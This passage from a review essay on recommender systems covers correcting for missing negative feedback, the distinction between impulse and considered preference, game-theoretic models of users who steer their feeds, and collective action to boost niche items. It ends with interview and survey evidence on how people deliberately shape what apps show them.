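The correction can't work for people who never press, because it can only enlarge responses that exist. Most of the Kuaishou users in the previous section gave no negative feedback in a month. Any error in the propensities also throws the correction off proportionally. If engineers think someone presses on 1 in 200 unwanted videos when the truth is 1 in 1,000, each of her presses counts for a fifth of what it should. One of the two methods that Schnabel and colleagues tried for estimating propensities requires a sample of opinions that people didn't volunteer. In their tests, however, correcting with rough estimates never did worse than not correcting at all.

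Large weights also make the result unstable. In the example, one accidental press by a light presser counts as 1,000 unwanted videos. Engineers often cap the weights to prevent this, but capping brings back some of the bias. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) still describes setting suitable propensities as a major challenge.

A less visible failure comes from unrecorded causes. On a bad evening, for example, someone may like videos less and also press more readily. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) proves that such a hidden factor biases the inverse-propensity estimate, and that using a few unbiased ratings only to tune the propensities doesn't remove the bias. The remedies that *PUID* (2026) reviews need information from outside the log, either to limit how strong the hidden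 factor could be or to supply unbiased ratings for the training itself.

### "See less often" as an anchor

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, supplied the outside information as an assumption. They worked on the notifications that Twitter's models chose to send, such as news that several acquaintances had liked a post. They treated whether a user valued a notification as a hidden yes-or-no quantity, $V$, and looked for one action whose meaning they were willing to take for granted. They called it the anchor, and picked the "See less often" button, $A$. Their assumption was

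$$P(V=1\mid A=1)=0$$

In words, nobody presses "See less often" on a notification they value.

The method needs three further conditions. A press must carry some information about value whatever else the user did. It must not cause any of the other behaviours in the model. And it must mean the same thing whether or not the user had clicked or opened the notification beforehand.

The argument is short when written for one pattern of behaviour, $b$, such as clicking on a notification and then replying. Since all the presses fall on unvalued notifications, the share of notifications with pattern $b$ that get a press equals the share that are unvalued, multiplied by the rate $r$ at which people press on unvalued ones. Rearranged, this gives

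$$P(V=0\mid b)=\frac{P(A=1\mid b)}{r}$$

If, to use invented figures, people press on 2% of the unvalued notifications they click and on 0.5% of all notifications they click and reply to, then a quarter of the notifications they replied to were unvalued and three quarters were valued. Dividing by the 2% press rate, $r$, corrects for the objections people don't report, just as dividing by the propensity does.

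The log doesn't contain $r$. To estimate it, Milli and colleagues set the overall share of valued notifications at one half. They also compared notifications Twitter had sent at random, which they assumed were worthless, with ones its algorithm had chosen, which they assumed were valued half the time. They call this step heuristic and warn that it needs care. An algorithm built to increase clicks will do so whether or not it increases value.

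The model was fitted to three days of data covering millions of users. The table gives the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given each behaviour. It shows estimates from the full model and from a version that omits the link between opening a notification and pressing the button.

| Behaviour | Full model | Without the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0.65 | 0.32 |
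| Watched a video in the post | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Replied | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Favourited | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Retweeted | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Stayed for more than 20 seconds | 0.99 | 0.30 |

With a starting point of 0.5, the version without the link implies that clicking on something is a sign of not wanting it. People often had to open a notification to see what it was before they could reject it, so clicks and presses went together. Similarly, Kuaishou users seemed to watch a video properly just before rejecting it. The full model allows for such checking, and its estimates are in roughly the expected order.

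That order is also the paper's main evidence. Milli and colleagues list comparison with users' survey answers as a further test but don't report one. Such a comparison might be useful because, in the last row of the table, staying for 20 seconds counts as better evidence of value than retweeting, even though people can stare at things they would rather not have seen.

The method is least reliable when people press for reasons other than not valuing the post. Suppose that 10% of the notifications people favourite are unvalued, and that $r$ is 2%. If people never pressed on the ones they value, the press rate among favourites would be 0.2%. Now suppose they also press on 0.2% of the favourites they do value, because they have seen enough of that account for the week. The press rate rises to 0.38%, and the formula puts the unvalued share at 19% instead of 10%. The error is largest for behaviours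 that normally accompany valued posts, because true objections to those posts are few. Meta's engineers have seen people like a post and then ask for less of it. Users who press to steer their feed would add to the error.

A designer can replace the zero with a small number, and the algebra still works if that number is correct and is the same whether or not people opened the notification first. The team had already rejected favouriting as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark posts or to end conversations. The model also doesn't account for differences between users, so the people who press most have the most influence on what counts as value for everyone.

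### Impulse and considered preference

The discussion so far has assumed that the user has one preference, which the data record badly. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a user with two conflicting preferences. For example, a guest who empties a bowl of crisps may love crisps, or may have wanted the host to move the bowl. In the paper's model, an impulsive part of the user, system 1, reacts to each item, and a forward-looking part, system 2, decides whether the visit is worthwhile. The paper treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones.

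System 2 gains an average value $\bar v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item the chance that it wants to continue is $q$. Each item costs it $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. System 1 takes the next item automatically with probability $p$, which the paper calls moreishness, whether or not system 2 has had enough. The expected length of a session $T$ and its expected net value $S$ are then

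$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each covers the items she wanted, and the second covers the items she watched after she wanted to stop. If $E[S]$ would be negative, she stays away altogether.

Suppose $\bar v=1.5$ and $W=1$. One person wants ten videos on average, watches ten and gets a net value of 5. Another wants eight, gets drawn into two more and ends up with a net value of $8\times0.5-2\times1=2$. Both average ten videos per session, so session length can't distinguish them. If the company then makes the second person's feed harder to stop watching, without improving it, until her sessions average twelve videos, her net value falls to zero. She quits if they get any longer, so her engagement is highest when she gets no net value from the feed.

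*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) names the general difficulty. In an inversion problem, the goal concerns a mental state but the data record only behaviour, so someone has to infer the state from the behaviour. More data improves predictions of behaviour but not this inference, which needs a theory of how the state produces the behaviour. The problem differs from missing feedback, because a complete record of every second of viewing would still contain the two extra videos.

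### Whether explicit feedback escapes the problem

A button press seems to be a better sign of what people want than watching is, because it takes a decision and some effort, while watching the next video takes neither. Some evidence suggests that deliberate choices do differ in the right direction. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who found that the main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after allowing for how interested users were in the posts. When users deliberately chose which posts they wanted to see, they showed no such bias. The pattern was also absent from Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which are based on choices that people make with more thought. The model in *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) includes a similar, reasonable assumption that people give more weight to enrichment, and less to temptation,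 when they rate something than when they choose it.

Ratings can also reflect the person someone would like to be. *Simple Surveys* (2019) recounts that Netflix replaced its five stars with a thumb up or down, partly to reduce the distinction people drew between "guilty pleasures" and "great films", so that ratings would better match what they kept watching. The thumbs also brought in many more ratings. The change made ratings better for predicting viewing, but it may have made them worse for finding out what people would choose on reflection, since the disagreement between stars and viewing was useful evidence of those choices.

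An aspirational press can still be accurate. When someone rejects celebrity gossip that she always watches, she may be expressing the considered preference that Kleinberg and colleagues want to serve, or she may be briefly ashamed of a harmless pleasure and miss it next week, and the press alone doesn't show which.

Stated interests are similarly ambiguous. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared what 698 news readers said interested them with what they clicked. The category they read most was on their stated list 77% of the time, against 62% when the researchers shuffled the lists between readers. But on average, only 23% of the categories on either a reader's stated list or their most-read list were on both. The rest of the reading could be impulse or interests that readers didn't think to mention. The paper allows for the second possibility and doesn't count the gap as a failure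 of the profiles.

A press made in anger can be as impulsive as a click, and social pressure can also affect feedback. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that people's ratings and reviews often become more like those of the group. This should affect a private "Not interested" less than a public like or a "Dear Algo" request that the user's followers can read.

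On balance, explicit feedback reduces the inversion problem but does not remove it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan similarly describe less automatic behaviours in general as less prone to bias but not unbiased. More usefully, they suggest comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. If a person keeps finishing illness videos but also keeps rejecting them, the disagreement indicates that watch time is a poor guide for that topic.

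### Obeying a press or weighing it

A recommender that treats a press as evidence will let later behaviour outweigh it. After the press in the first example, the odds that the item was unwanted were 10 to 1. Suppose a recommender assigns the same odds to a whole topic being unwanted, and that a person is twice as likely to finish a video on a topic she wants as on one she doesn't. Each finished video then halves the odds. After four, they are 10 to 16, so the recommender now rates the topic as probably wanted. If she finished those four videos out of dread, that estimate is wrong, and she will think the button is broken. She may well stop pressing it, which leaves the recommender with even less explicit feedback.

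If the press is an instruction, the four videos make no difference. Trattner, who wants explicit removals to stay in effect, points out that treating a removal as another signal leaves the user unsure when it will stop applying. He reports that the European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors similarly recommend feedback with "swift, direct and lasting effects".

Obeying a press can do harm if the press was a slip or the recommender misread its scope. With the invented odds of 10 to 1, hiding the rejected item is worthwhile unless missing a wanted item is more than ten times as bad as seeing an unwanted one. The chance that she objected to the whole topic was only 27%, so hiding the topic is worthwhile only if seeing an unwanted video on it is at least 2.7 times as bad as missing one she would have liked. That may be true of illness videos for a frightened person,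 but it probably isn't true of cat videos. Wrongly hiding a topic is also hard to discover, because she can't watch or like videos that never appear, and the recommender gets no evidence to correct its rule. If a topic returns too soon, she can at least object again.

It seems sensible for a recommender to obey a request as far as its words go and treat anything beyond them as a guess. There is then little justification for weighing "Don't recommend channel" against watch time, while any effect of "Not interested" beyond the post itself should be open to revision. Written requests can express more than a button press. Trattner's example, "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos", protects one source and restricts one subject, though the recommender would still have to decide how far to reduce the videos and for how long.

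## Theory of users who act in order to steer

Methods that correct for missing feedback usually assume that a person's reaction to a video depends only on the person and the video, not on the system that chose it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, call this the exogeneity assumption. It fails for Ariela, the design student who skips videos she enjoys because she expects Douyin to act on the skips. She would presumably watch the same videos on an app that ignored skips. In a laboratory test, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), some participants likewise reported ignoring content they like so that they wouldn't get too much of it.

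Slips and bad moods also make signals misleading, but engineers can estimate how common they are and allow for them. Steering is harder to correct for because it changes whenever the company changes its system. Cen and colleagues imagine Facebook noticing that people choose their likes to shape their feeds, and measuring how long they stay on each post instead. Once people find out, they start managing how they scroll, so the new signal becomes misleading in the same way.

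### The signalling game

Economists speak of a signalling game when one side knows something that the other doesn't and acts partly to reveal it. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, built such a game after about 60% of the 100 TikTok users they surveyed said that they acted to influence their feeds. It has three phases:

1. The company commits to a policy, a rule that turns each possible viewing record into the kind of content the feed will show later.
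2. In the "cold start", the recommender knows nothing about a new user and shows her a random mix. She knows the policy and decides how much of each kind to watch.
3. The recommender applies the policy to her record and serves her the kind of content it picks.

Her total payoff is

$$U=\sum_j p_j\bigl(2\min\{a_j,\theta_j\}-a_j\bigr)+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,E\bigl[\theta_{g(q)}\bigr]$$

where $p_j$ is how often the cold start shows content of kind $j$, $\theta_j$ is the share of it she likes, and $a_j$ is the share she watches. Her viewing produces a record $q$, the policy $g$ turns the record into a recommendation, and $\delta$ sets how much she cares about the future. Watching a video she likes is worth 1 and watching one she dislikes costs 1. The first part of the formula is largest when $a_j=\theta_j$, meaning that she watches exactly what she likes. Any reason to do otherwise comes from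 the second part.

Haupt and colleagues compare two ways for the company to choose its policy. In a naive-platform equilibrium, it picks the policy that would be best if everyone watched only what they liked, and users then respond as suits them. The company's beliefs about its users fit all the data it collects, so nothing alerts it to the mistake. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after an economic model in which one side moves first, the company foresees how users will respond and picks the policy that is best given those responses.

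They prove that honest viewing cannot be an equilibrium on a naive platform if people care enough about the future. The proof assumes that the policy serves at least two kinds of content, that nobody is indifferent between them, and that everyone likes some but not all of the content of each kind.

### A birdwatcher who skips comedy

The following example is based on one in the paper. The numbers are recomputed here, because the formula printed there makes the "minority" more than half of all users. Suppose that 55% of users are football fans and 45% are birdwatchers, and that they like these shares of three kinds of video:

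| | Football | Comedy | Birdwatching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football fans | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Birdwatchers | 0% | 90% | 90% |

The cold start shows the three kinds of video equally often. It is so short that even a user who watched everything would watch only one video on average, so many records are blank. The period after it counts twice as much.

Suppose birdwatchers have got into the habit of skipping comedy, while football fans watch whatever they like. A naive recommender assumes that viewing records reflect users' tastes. It recommends birdwatching to anyone who has watched any birdwatching, and football to anyone who has watched only comedy, because birdwatchers never seem to watch comedy. It also recommends birdwatching to users with blank records, who are slightly more likely to be birdwatchers (53%).

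If one birdwatcher went back to watching the comedy she enjoys, she would gain 0.30 during the cold start. But she would have a 26% chance of watching at least one comedy and a 74% chance of watching no birdwatching, so there is a 19% chance that her record would contain only comedy. In that case her feed would fill with football, and she would lose birdwatching worth 1.80. The expected loss of 0.35 is larger than the gain, so she keeps skipping comedy.

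| What the birdwatchers do | Cold start | Afterwards | Total for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She watches comedy, the others skip it | 0.60 | 1.45 | 2.05 |
| She and the others all skip comedy | 0.30 | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| Nobody skips comedy | 0.60 | 1.80 | 2.40 |

The last row is higher because the recommender would learn that both groups like comedy, and could safely serve it whenever a user's group was uncertain. With these numbers, nobody would then gain by skipping, so each birdwatcher skips only because the others do.

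The football fans lose as well. More than half of them end the cold start with a blank record and get birdwatching, which lowers their average payoff from 2.49 to 1.57. The short cold start exaggerates this loss, since longer records would rarely be blank. Still, both groups would do better here if the company stopped personalising and showed everyone comedy. Haupt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own version.

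This happens even though the model gives the company and its users the same payoffs. When a birdwatcher skips comedy, she makes watching comedy look like a sign of being a football fan, for everyone, and she has no reason to take that into account. Haupt and colleagues prove a general version for populations with two types of user. If one type distorts its viewing, each member would do at least as well if the others of her type stopped. The distortions exaggerate the difference between the groups, so a birdwatcher has to exaggerate her tastes more before the recommender classes her as one.

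The result depends on users knowing the policy, which real users can only guess at. It also depends on the recommender learning nothing after the cold start. A real one keeps learning, so a birdwatcher whose feed filled with football could correct it by skipping the football videos. That makes her response to any one video matter less, but it may also give her a reason to keep skipping comedy for as long as she uses the app.

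### Three proposed remedies

Moving from the naive policy to the Stackelberg one can't make users worse off on average in this model, because the company could always keep the old policy. But to find the Stackelberg policy, the company needs to know the true mix of tastes, and few companies have much viewing data that steering hasn't affected. Haupt and colleagues therefore propose three changes that require less knowledge.

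The first is to make the recommender assume that the minority is larger than it looks, much as engineers duplicate training examples from a small group. The recommender then attributes doubtful records to the minority more often, so members of the minority have less need to prove who they are. However, it also misreads the majority's doubtful records more often. In the example above, the recommender already attributes doubtful blank records to the birdwatchers, which hurts the football fans.

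Their second proposal is an automatic incognito mode, in which the company promises not to learn from certain content and tells users so. This works well in the example. If comedy views didn't count, the birdwatcher could watch comedy freely, and she would get the full 2.40 as long as the recommender could still serve comedy when unsure. The promise works only if users believe it, and Haupt and colleagues expect some loss in later recommendations because the recommender has less data. Their general argument that the promise can't do harm is weaker. Restricting a player's options can create new equilibria, which they assume it never does. If an outcome was unstable only because one side was tempted to depart from it, removing the temptation makes the outcome stable.

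The third is to change what the cold start shows. Showing videos that people like makes the phase more pleasant, but it usually reveals less about each person than showing videos that divide the groups. Nearly everyone in the example likes comedy, so the recommender learns little by showing it.

Explicit feedback could also solve this problem, because it lets users signal what they want separately from what they watch. A birdwatcher with a working "more birdwatching" button could keep watching the comedy she likes and press the button, provided the recommender gave the press enough weight to outweigh the comedy in her record. This is one of the better theoretical arguments for having such buttons.

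### When the company wants her to stay longer

Many companies earn more when people watch for longer. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks what burden steering places on a user when the algorithm maximises watching time. Shirali adopts the divided user from Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a deliberate system 2 decides whether to start watching something and an impulsive system 1 decides how long to continue.

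Suppose a woman watches gossip for 20 minutes once she starts, and a documentary for 5, though she gets more out of the documentary. If she always accepts both, an algorithm that maximizes watch time will recommend gossip. For documentaries to produce more watch time on average, she has to accept gossip less than a quarter of the time, since $\tfrac14\times20=5$, while still accepting every documentary. Each time she refuses gossip, she gives up some enjoyment now and benefits only through later recommendations.

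Shirali proves that a user who plans beyond a critical horizon can align the algorithm with her interests. For a user with a shorter horizon, refusing recommendations isn't worthwhile, and she ends up watching what serves the algorithm's objective. The critical horizon can be long, and it depends on other users because the algorithm starts from what it has learned about people in general.

A small, visible and slightly tiresome action, such as an extra click, shortens the horizon considerably. It lets the user object without refusing to watch, so she gives up less for each signal. "Not interested" is roughly this kind of action. However, Shirali's model assumes that users know the click exists and that the algorithm interprets it correctly. Searching a menu for a button takes effort, and users who can't find it send no signal. The results also assume that the algorithm has enough data to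 infer users' strategies and that users commit to consistent ones, which is a lot to expect of people scrolling casually.

### How steering can help the feed and spoil the data

Cen and colleagues study a game in which the company declares its algorithm first and a single user responds to it. The company has a fixed set of models of what users are like, and updates its belief in each by Bayes' rule as she reacts. A naive user takes whatever action is best at the moment. A strategic user works out which belief the company will settle on in the long run, and picks the behaviour that maximises the value of the resulting feed minus the effort of acting against her impulses.

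Their main example has three models of a user: one who clicks only on horror films, one who clicks only on comedies, and one who clicks on anything. Suppose, to add invented numbers, that a woman likes 60% of the horror films and 40% of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the company settles on the third model and shows her equal numbers of horror films and comedies, so she clicks on 50 films in every 100. If she never clicks on a comedy, it settles on the first model and shows her 99% horror, so she clicks on about 59. She sees more films she likes and the company gets more clicks, but its model of her is now wrong.

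Cen and colleagues prove that such steering never lowers the company's payoff when the algorithm stays fixed and the two sides' payoffs match. Partial agreement can be enough, as in the example, where the company gains from every click and the user only from clicks on films she likes. The birdwatchers, by contrast, harmed everyone by steering a company that shared their goals. The results differ because Cen and colleagues consider one user facing an algorithm whose rules don't change in response to her, whereas Haupt and colleagues consider a whole group whose behaviour determines what the recommender infers about each member.

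The company's forecasts go wrong when it uses its records to predict how users would respond to a different algorithm. Suppose it considers one that demotes violent films and so shows everyone mostly comedy. This woman has no recorded clicks on comedies, so the company forecasts that she will click on almost nothing. In fact she would click on about 40 films in 100, because she would no longer have a reason to hold back. Cen and colleagues show that such a forecast can even predict a loss from a change that would bring a gain. The company might then reject a safer algorithm because users had learned to distort their clicks under the old one.

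Their general theorem is that for some users, an arbitrarily small change to the algorithm can make the forecast nearly as wrong as possible, even if the company's models can fit almost any behaviour. This can happen because a slight change in the rules may make a completely different way of steering work best. The theorem is a worst-case result, which shows that such users and changes can exist under some technical conditions on payoffs, but not how common they are. If the user is naive, the company can make the same forecast as accurate as it likes by using finer models, provided its algorithm treats similar users similarly.

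Adding more detailed models can backfire too. The horror fan does well because the company misreads her in a useful way. If it added a fourth model that matched her clicks more closely but led to a feed she disliked, she would have to distort her behaviour further to avoid that feed, and the company could get fewer clicks.

Cen and colleagues favour removing the reason for steering. They call an algorithm trustworthy if honest behaviour serves the user at least as well as strategic behaviour and gives her at least some minimum payoff, $\kappa$. Without the minimum, a feed of videos that everyone hates would count as trustworthy, because nobody would have a reason to steer it. They recommend meaningful ways to give feedback and a choice of several algorithms, so that someone who wants junk one evening and lectures the next can switch between them instead of keeping two accounts. Both suggestions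 are sensible, though a choice of feeds removes the reason to steer only if one of the feeds suits the person.

### Whether to read behaviour as teaching

If some people are steering, a recommender could try to take that into account when interpreting their behaviour. It might treat Ariela's skips as a request for variety from someone who likes these videos. The risk is that most skips come from people who are merely bored, and the recommender would misread those skips.

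*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies whether a robot that learns a person's goal by watching her should assume that she is teaching it. A literal human just pursues her goal, while a teaching human picks actions that will make the goal clear to a robot that takes her literally. Suppose a robot needs to find out whether it may walk on the grass, and sees someone take the pavement. A literal human might have done that even if the grass was allowed. A teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot that expects teaching concludes that the grass is forbidden. If the human wasn't teaching, that conclusion is far too strong. A robot that takes a teacher literally learns less than it could, but what it does learn moves it towards the right answer.

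They prove that this holds for any task in which the two share the same payoff. Let $V$ be that payoff, followed by two letters, T for teaching and L for literal. The first letter describes the human and the second what the robot assumes about her. Then

$$V_{TT}\ \ge\ V_{TL}\ \ge\ V_{LL}\ \ge\ V_{LT}$$

The proof takes one step for each inequality. The robot that expects teaching is by definition the best response to a human who teaches, so it does at least as well with her as the literal robot does. With the literal robot, the human who teaches does by definition at least as well as the literal human. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so the robot that expects teaching can't do better with that human. Wrongly assuming that people teach is therefore at least as bad as wrongly assuming that they don't.

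Experimental data gave the literal robot even more support. Sixty people had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some carrying a penalty, and the robot had to infer which colours were safe. Even when participants knew that another person would learn from their route, the literal robot guessed slightly better than the teaching robot, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Only 70% of these participants fitted the model of a teacher better than the literal model. In simulations with that mixture, the teaching robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture accounts for only part of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify.

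A better model of behaviour doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a feed version of their counterexample, three people who like cat videos and six who dislike them each react to one. Of those who like them, two finish and one skips. Of those who dislike them, two skip and four press "Not interested". One model has the behaviour exactly right: a third of each group skips. If it assumes the groups are equally large, it gives even odds that a skipper dislikes cat videos. A second model makes the same assumption about group size but wrongly assumes that two thirds of the people who dislike cat videos skip. It predicts behaviour worse, but it gives odds of two to one that a skipper dislikes them, which is correct for these three skips because its two errors cancel out. Engineers therefore can't judge how well a model infers taste by how well it predicts the next click.

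The clearest danger in assuming that a feed's users are teaching it is that the recommender would treat every video not marked "Not interested" as one the viewer approved of, when most people never press the button. Taking behaviour literally is the safer default, although it misreads Ariela. The ranking applies to one person and one robot with a shared goal, so it doesn't cover companies that profit from longer viewing. It is also consistent with the Stackelberg policy's advantage over the naive one, because the Stackelberg policy starts from correct knowledge of how users will respond. Milli and Dragan show what can go wrong when a designer mistakenly thinks she has that knowledge.

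### Steering other people's feeds

Recommenders learn about each user from the others, so people can also steer on someone else's behalf. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025), 32 of the 100 users surveyed had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. For instance, readers on TikTok have organised to boost books by marginalised authors whom they thought the app was suppressing.

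The model by Fedorova and colleagues starts from a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item. The recommender can't learn every entry, so it summarises the table by a few patterns of taste and discards the weak ones. A pattern's strength is called its singular value. If a group of people all give one book a rating of 1 and rate nothing else, the singular value of their pattern is the square root of the group's size.

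Suppose 100 people like only a bestseller and nine like only an obscure novel. These two patterns in the ratings have strengths of 10 and 3. If the recommender discards any pattern with a strength below 4, it loses the second one and shows all nine the bestseller, which they don't want. Now suppose 36 of the bestseller's readers start interacting with the novel as if they rated it 0.9. The second pattern's strength rises to 4.9, so the recommender keeps it. The nine get their novel, and the 36 still get the bestseller because their rating for it is 1, which is higher than the 0.9 for the novel.

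More help isn't always better. If all 100 joined in, the second pattern would fall to 2.2, below even its original strength. The two books would have almost the same audience, so the recommender would merge them into one pattern and go on showing the nine the bestseller. Fedorova and colleagues give a condition that guarantees success:

$$\alpha^2<\min\{\sigma^2,\ \eta^2C+\lVert r\rVert^2\}-\eta\sqrt{n}\,A$$

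Here $\alpha$ is the cut-off, $\sigma$ is the strength of the majority's weakest pattern, and $C$ people each boost the niche item by $\eta$. The genuine ratings of that item contribute $\lVert r\rVert^2$. There are $n$ popular items, and $A$ is the largest total rating that the participants give to any one of them, so the last term is a penalty for overlap with popular taste. The boost must also stay below every majority user's rating of her own favourite, or some participants would start getting the niche item themselves. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the example with 36 helpers works without meeting it.

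In the model, the minority gains and nobody's recommendations get worse. A company that earns money from engagement gains too, because the protesters interact with more content than they otherwise would. But the model counts only the value of what the recommender shows each person, so it leaves out the time the 36 readers spend on a novel that doesn't interest them. The main results also assume that majority and minority tastes don't overlap, that the target item's fans like nothing else, and that every participant's boost is the same size, though Fedorova and colleagues prove similar results under looser conditions.

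Fedorova and colleagues also ran a simulation with real reading histories from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model on data from about 85,000 users to choose two books out of four for each reader. Before any collective action, the model's success rate at recommending ten little-known target books to readers who wanted them ranged from 7% to 58%, depending on the book. They then altered the training data as if 80% of the readers of popular books had each added a target book to their shelves and interacted with an older book by a target author. The rates rose to between 90% and 100%, and overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Each rate is based on only 10 to 26 test readers. A more serious limitation is that a real campaign is unlikely to reach 80% participation. They expect smaller groups to succeed but didn't test any.

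A much smaller group can be enough if it chooses carefully where to act. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who each add one new song to a playlist they already own. They took a model that the streaming service Deezer had used to recommend the next songs for a playlist, and trained it on nearly a million Spotify playlists. They measured success by amplification, the share of test playlists for which the model recommended the song divided by the share of training playlists that the fans altered.

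A group with 0.02% of the playlists, or about 200, achieved nothing by putting the song in a random position. Putting it straight after the rarest song in each playlist gave an amplification of about 23, which meant the model recommended the song for roughly 1 test playlist in 220. Thousands of playlists show what people usually play after a popular song, but there may be no other examples for a rare one, so a single insertion can decide what the model recommends. Larger groups did better by putting the song just before popular ones, where they had enough playlists to compete with the existing examples. Fans don't need access to the model, but they need to know which songs are rare. Using play counts collected from Spotify's website, a group with 1% of the playlists got over 85% of the effect it would have had with perfect information.

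Each recommendation the song gains is taken from another song. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that these losses were spread across songs of all levels of popularity, with no single artist bearing most of them. The quality of recommendations hardly fell for the fans or for other listeners, so the technique does the company little harm. The researchers trained the model on altered data and counted its recommendations, but they didn't measure whether listeners would play the song or skip it. Skips would presumably count against the song the next time the company trained its model. The technique would also work for the fans of a star, or for one person who controls a few hundred playlists, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that it could then widen the inequality it was meant to reduce.

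## What users say they do, and a laboratory test of deliberate steering

Game models of steering assume that users know their behaviour shapes their feeds and plan accordingly. Interviews, surveys and one laboratory experiment suggest that many real users do something similar. But they have more reasons for doing so than the models include, and often have only a weak understanding of what works.

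### Which signals people choose, and why

Between December 2022 and April 2023, Li and colleagues interviewed 34 people who used Douyin, Xiaohongshu (a Chinese app for sharing posts and videos, called RedNote in English) and similar apps. The participants described 28 kinds of behaviour that an app could take as feedback. Thirteen of these, such as sharing a post with a friend, were ordinary use that wasn't meant to steer the feed. The table lists the other fifteen, with the number of people who mentioned each.

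| Explicit feedback | People | Intentional implicit feedback | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press "Not interested" | 21 | Ignore or swipe past a post | 20 |
| Use or follow hashtags | 4 | Start a new search | 19 |
| Report a post or user | 3 | Click on a post or its comments | 14 |
| Turn off personalisation | 3 | Stop using the app or switch to another | 12 |
| Choose topics of interest | 3 | Stay longer on a post | 4 |
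| Block a user | 2 | Like a post | 2 |
| | | Follow a user | 2 |
| | | Refresh the feed | 2 |
| | | Talk aloud so that the app overhears | 1 |

Li and colleagues also counted how often participants linked each type of feedback to a purpose. Participants used both deliberate types mostly to change the feed (31 of 35 links for explicit feedback and 44 of 58 for intentional implicit feedback), but for different changes. They relied on behaviour, above all searching for something new, in 24 of the 29 cases where they wanted more variety. They used buttons in 10 of the 12 cases where they wanted to get rid of adverts and offensive posts. They used both to get more relevant posts, with 18 cases of behaviour and 14 of buttons.

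Some participants had reasons not to press "Not interested" on a post that didn't interest them. One woman pressed it only when she "deeply detested" a post, and otherwise swiped on. Another worried that if many people pressed it, the post might not reach those who needed it. She may well have been right, since recommenders commonly learn from everybody's reactions. A third participant pressed the button on posts too similar to one another, hoping to see "more niche content". She may still have liked the subject, which would contradict Milli and colleagues' assumption that nobody presses Twitter's "See less often" button on something they value.

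Searching is just as ambiguous. Nineteen people searched to change their feeds, and 21 described searching just to find something out. One participant looked up exam centres and then got posts about good-luck rituals for exams, which made her anxious even though she didn't believe in them. She also used searches to object to what she was shown and "override the overwhelming content". Another woman had searched many times for the anime series *Haikyuu!!* and got a feed full of its merchandise, which kept appearing after she moved on to a different series and searched for that instead.

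People also described correcting one signal with another. After finishing one long video, a participant had to press "Not interested" several times on related posts to undo the effect. Others gave up on signals and stayed away for a while to "let the recommendation system cool down". An absence doesn't identify the topic that drove the person away, though one participant whose feed had filled with videos about AI saw fewer of them after returning.

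Li and colleagues invented Ariela as an illustration. Their interviewees reported swiping past posts that bored them or resembled too many others, but none in the findings described skipping videos they enjoyed, as Ariela does.

Interviews like these are good evidence of why people use feedback buttons, but not of how many people use them or how often. Li and colleagues recruited participants through social media, personal networks and referrals, and 25 of the 34 were between 18 and 25. Of the 34, 21 (62%) mentioned "Not interested", but only about 29% of users pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once in the month of Kuaishou data that De Toni and colleagues analysed. Both figures can be accurate, because someone who uses a button may still go a month without pressing it.

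### Liking what they dislike and hiding what they like

Haupt and colleagues found clearer cases of misleading signals in a survey they ran before building their game model. They asked 100 American TikTok users, mostly through free-text questions, how the app learned about them and what they did about it. One respondent pressed like even on items they didn't like, "just to see more of that type stuff". When the feed became too dark, they pressed like on animal videos and comedy to get away from it. Another sorted videos into "correct" and "wrong" categories and watched the correct ones to the end, "even if I am not interested in that particular video".

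Haupt and colleagues also quote people who kept interests from the app. One had "an acute interest in religion" but preferred to pursue it somewhere less frivolous. Another was interested in hiking but followed no hikers, and wrote, "tiktok doesn't know i have an interest in it". These are weaker evidence of steering than the false likes. The hiker may never have looked for hiking videos. The first person preferred to keep religion off TikTok, which therefore has incomplete information about their interests, but the resulting feed is presumably the one they want.

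Answers to a question about a private mode more closely resemble Ariela's behaviour. About 30% said they would use TikTok differently if it had a mode that didn't record what they watched. Ten people said they would watch things they currently avoided being associated with, such as embarrassing videos. Nine would watch things they liked but didn't want to "clog" their feeds, and another nine would explore new subjects. At least some of these people therefore skip videos they would enjoy because of what TikTok might recommend afterwards.

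Music listeners reported similar habits in the survey that accompanies *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, an experiment by Cen, Ilyas, Allen, Li and Mądry. Some held back likes, and others opened separate accounts so that a link from a friend wouldn't affect their main one. One respondent clicked "like" on YouTube videos they disliked and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, and sometimes left the room while a video played. This person wanted to be "purposefully unpredictable" and used their subscription list to find what they really wanted to watch.

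### A music player with a random playlist

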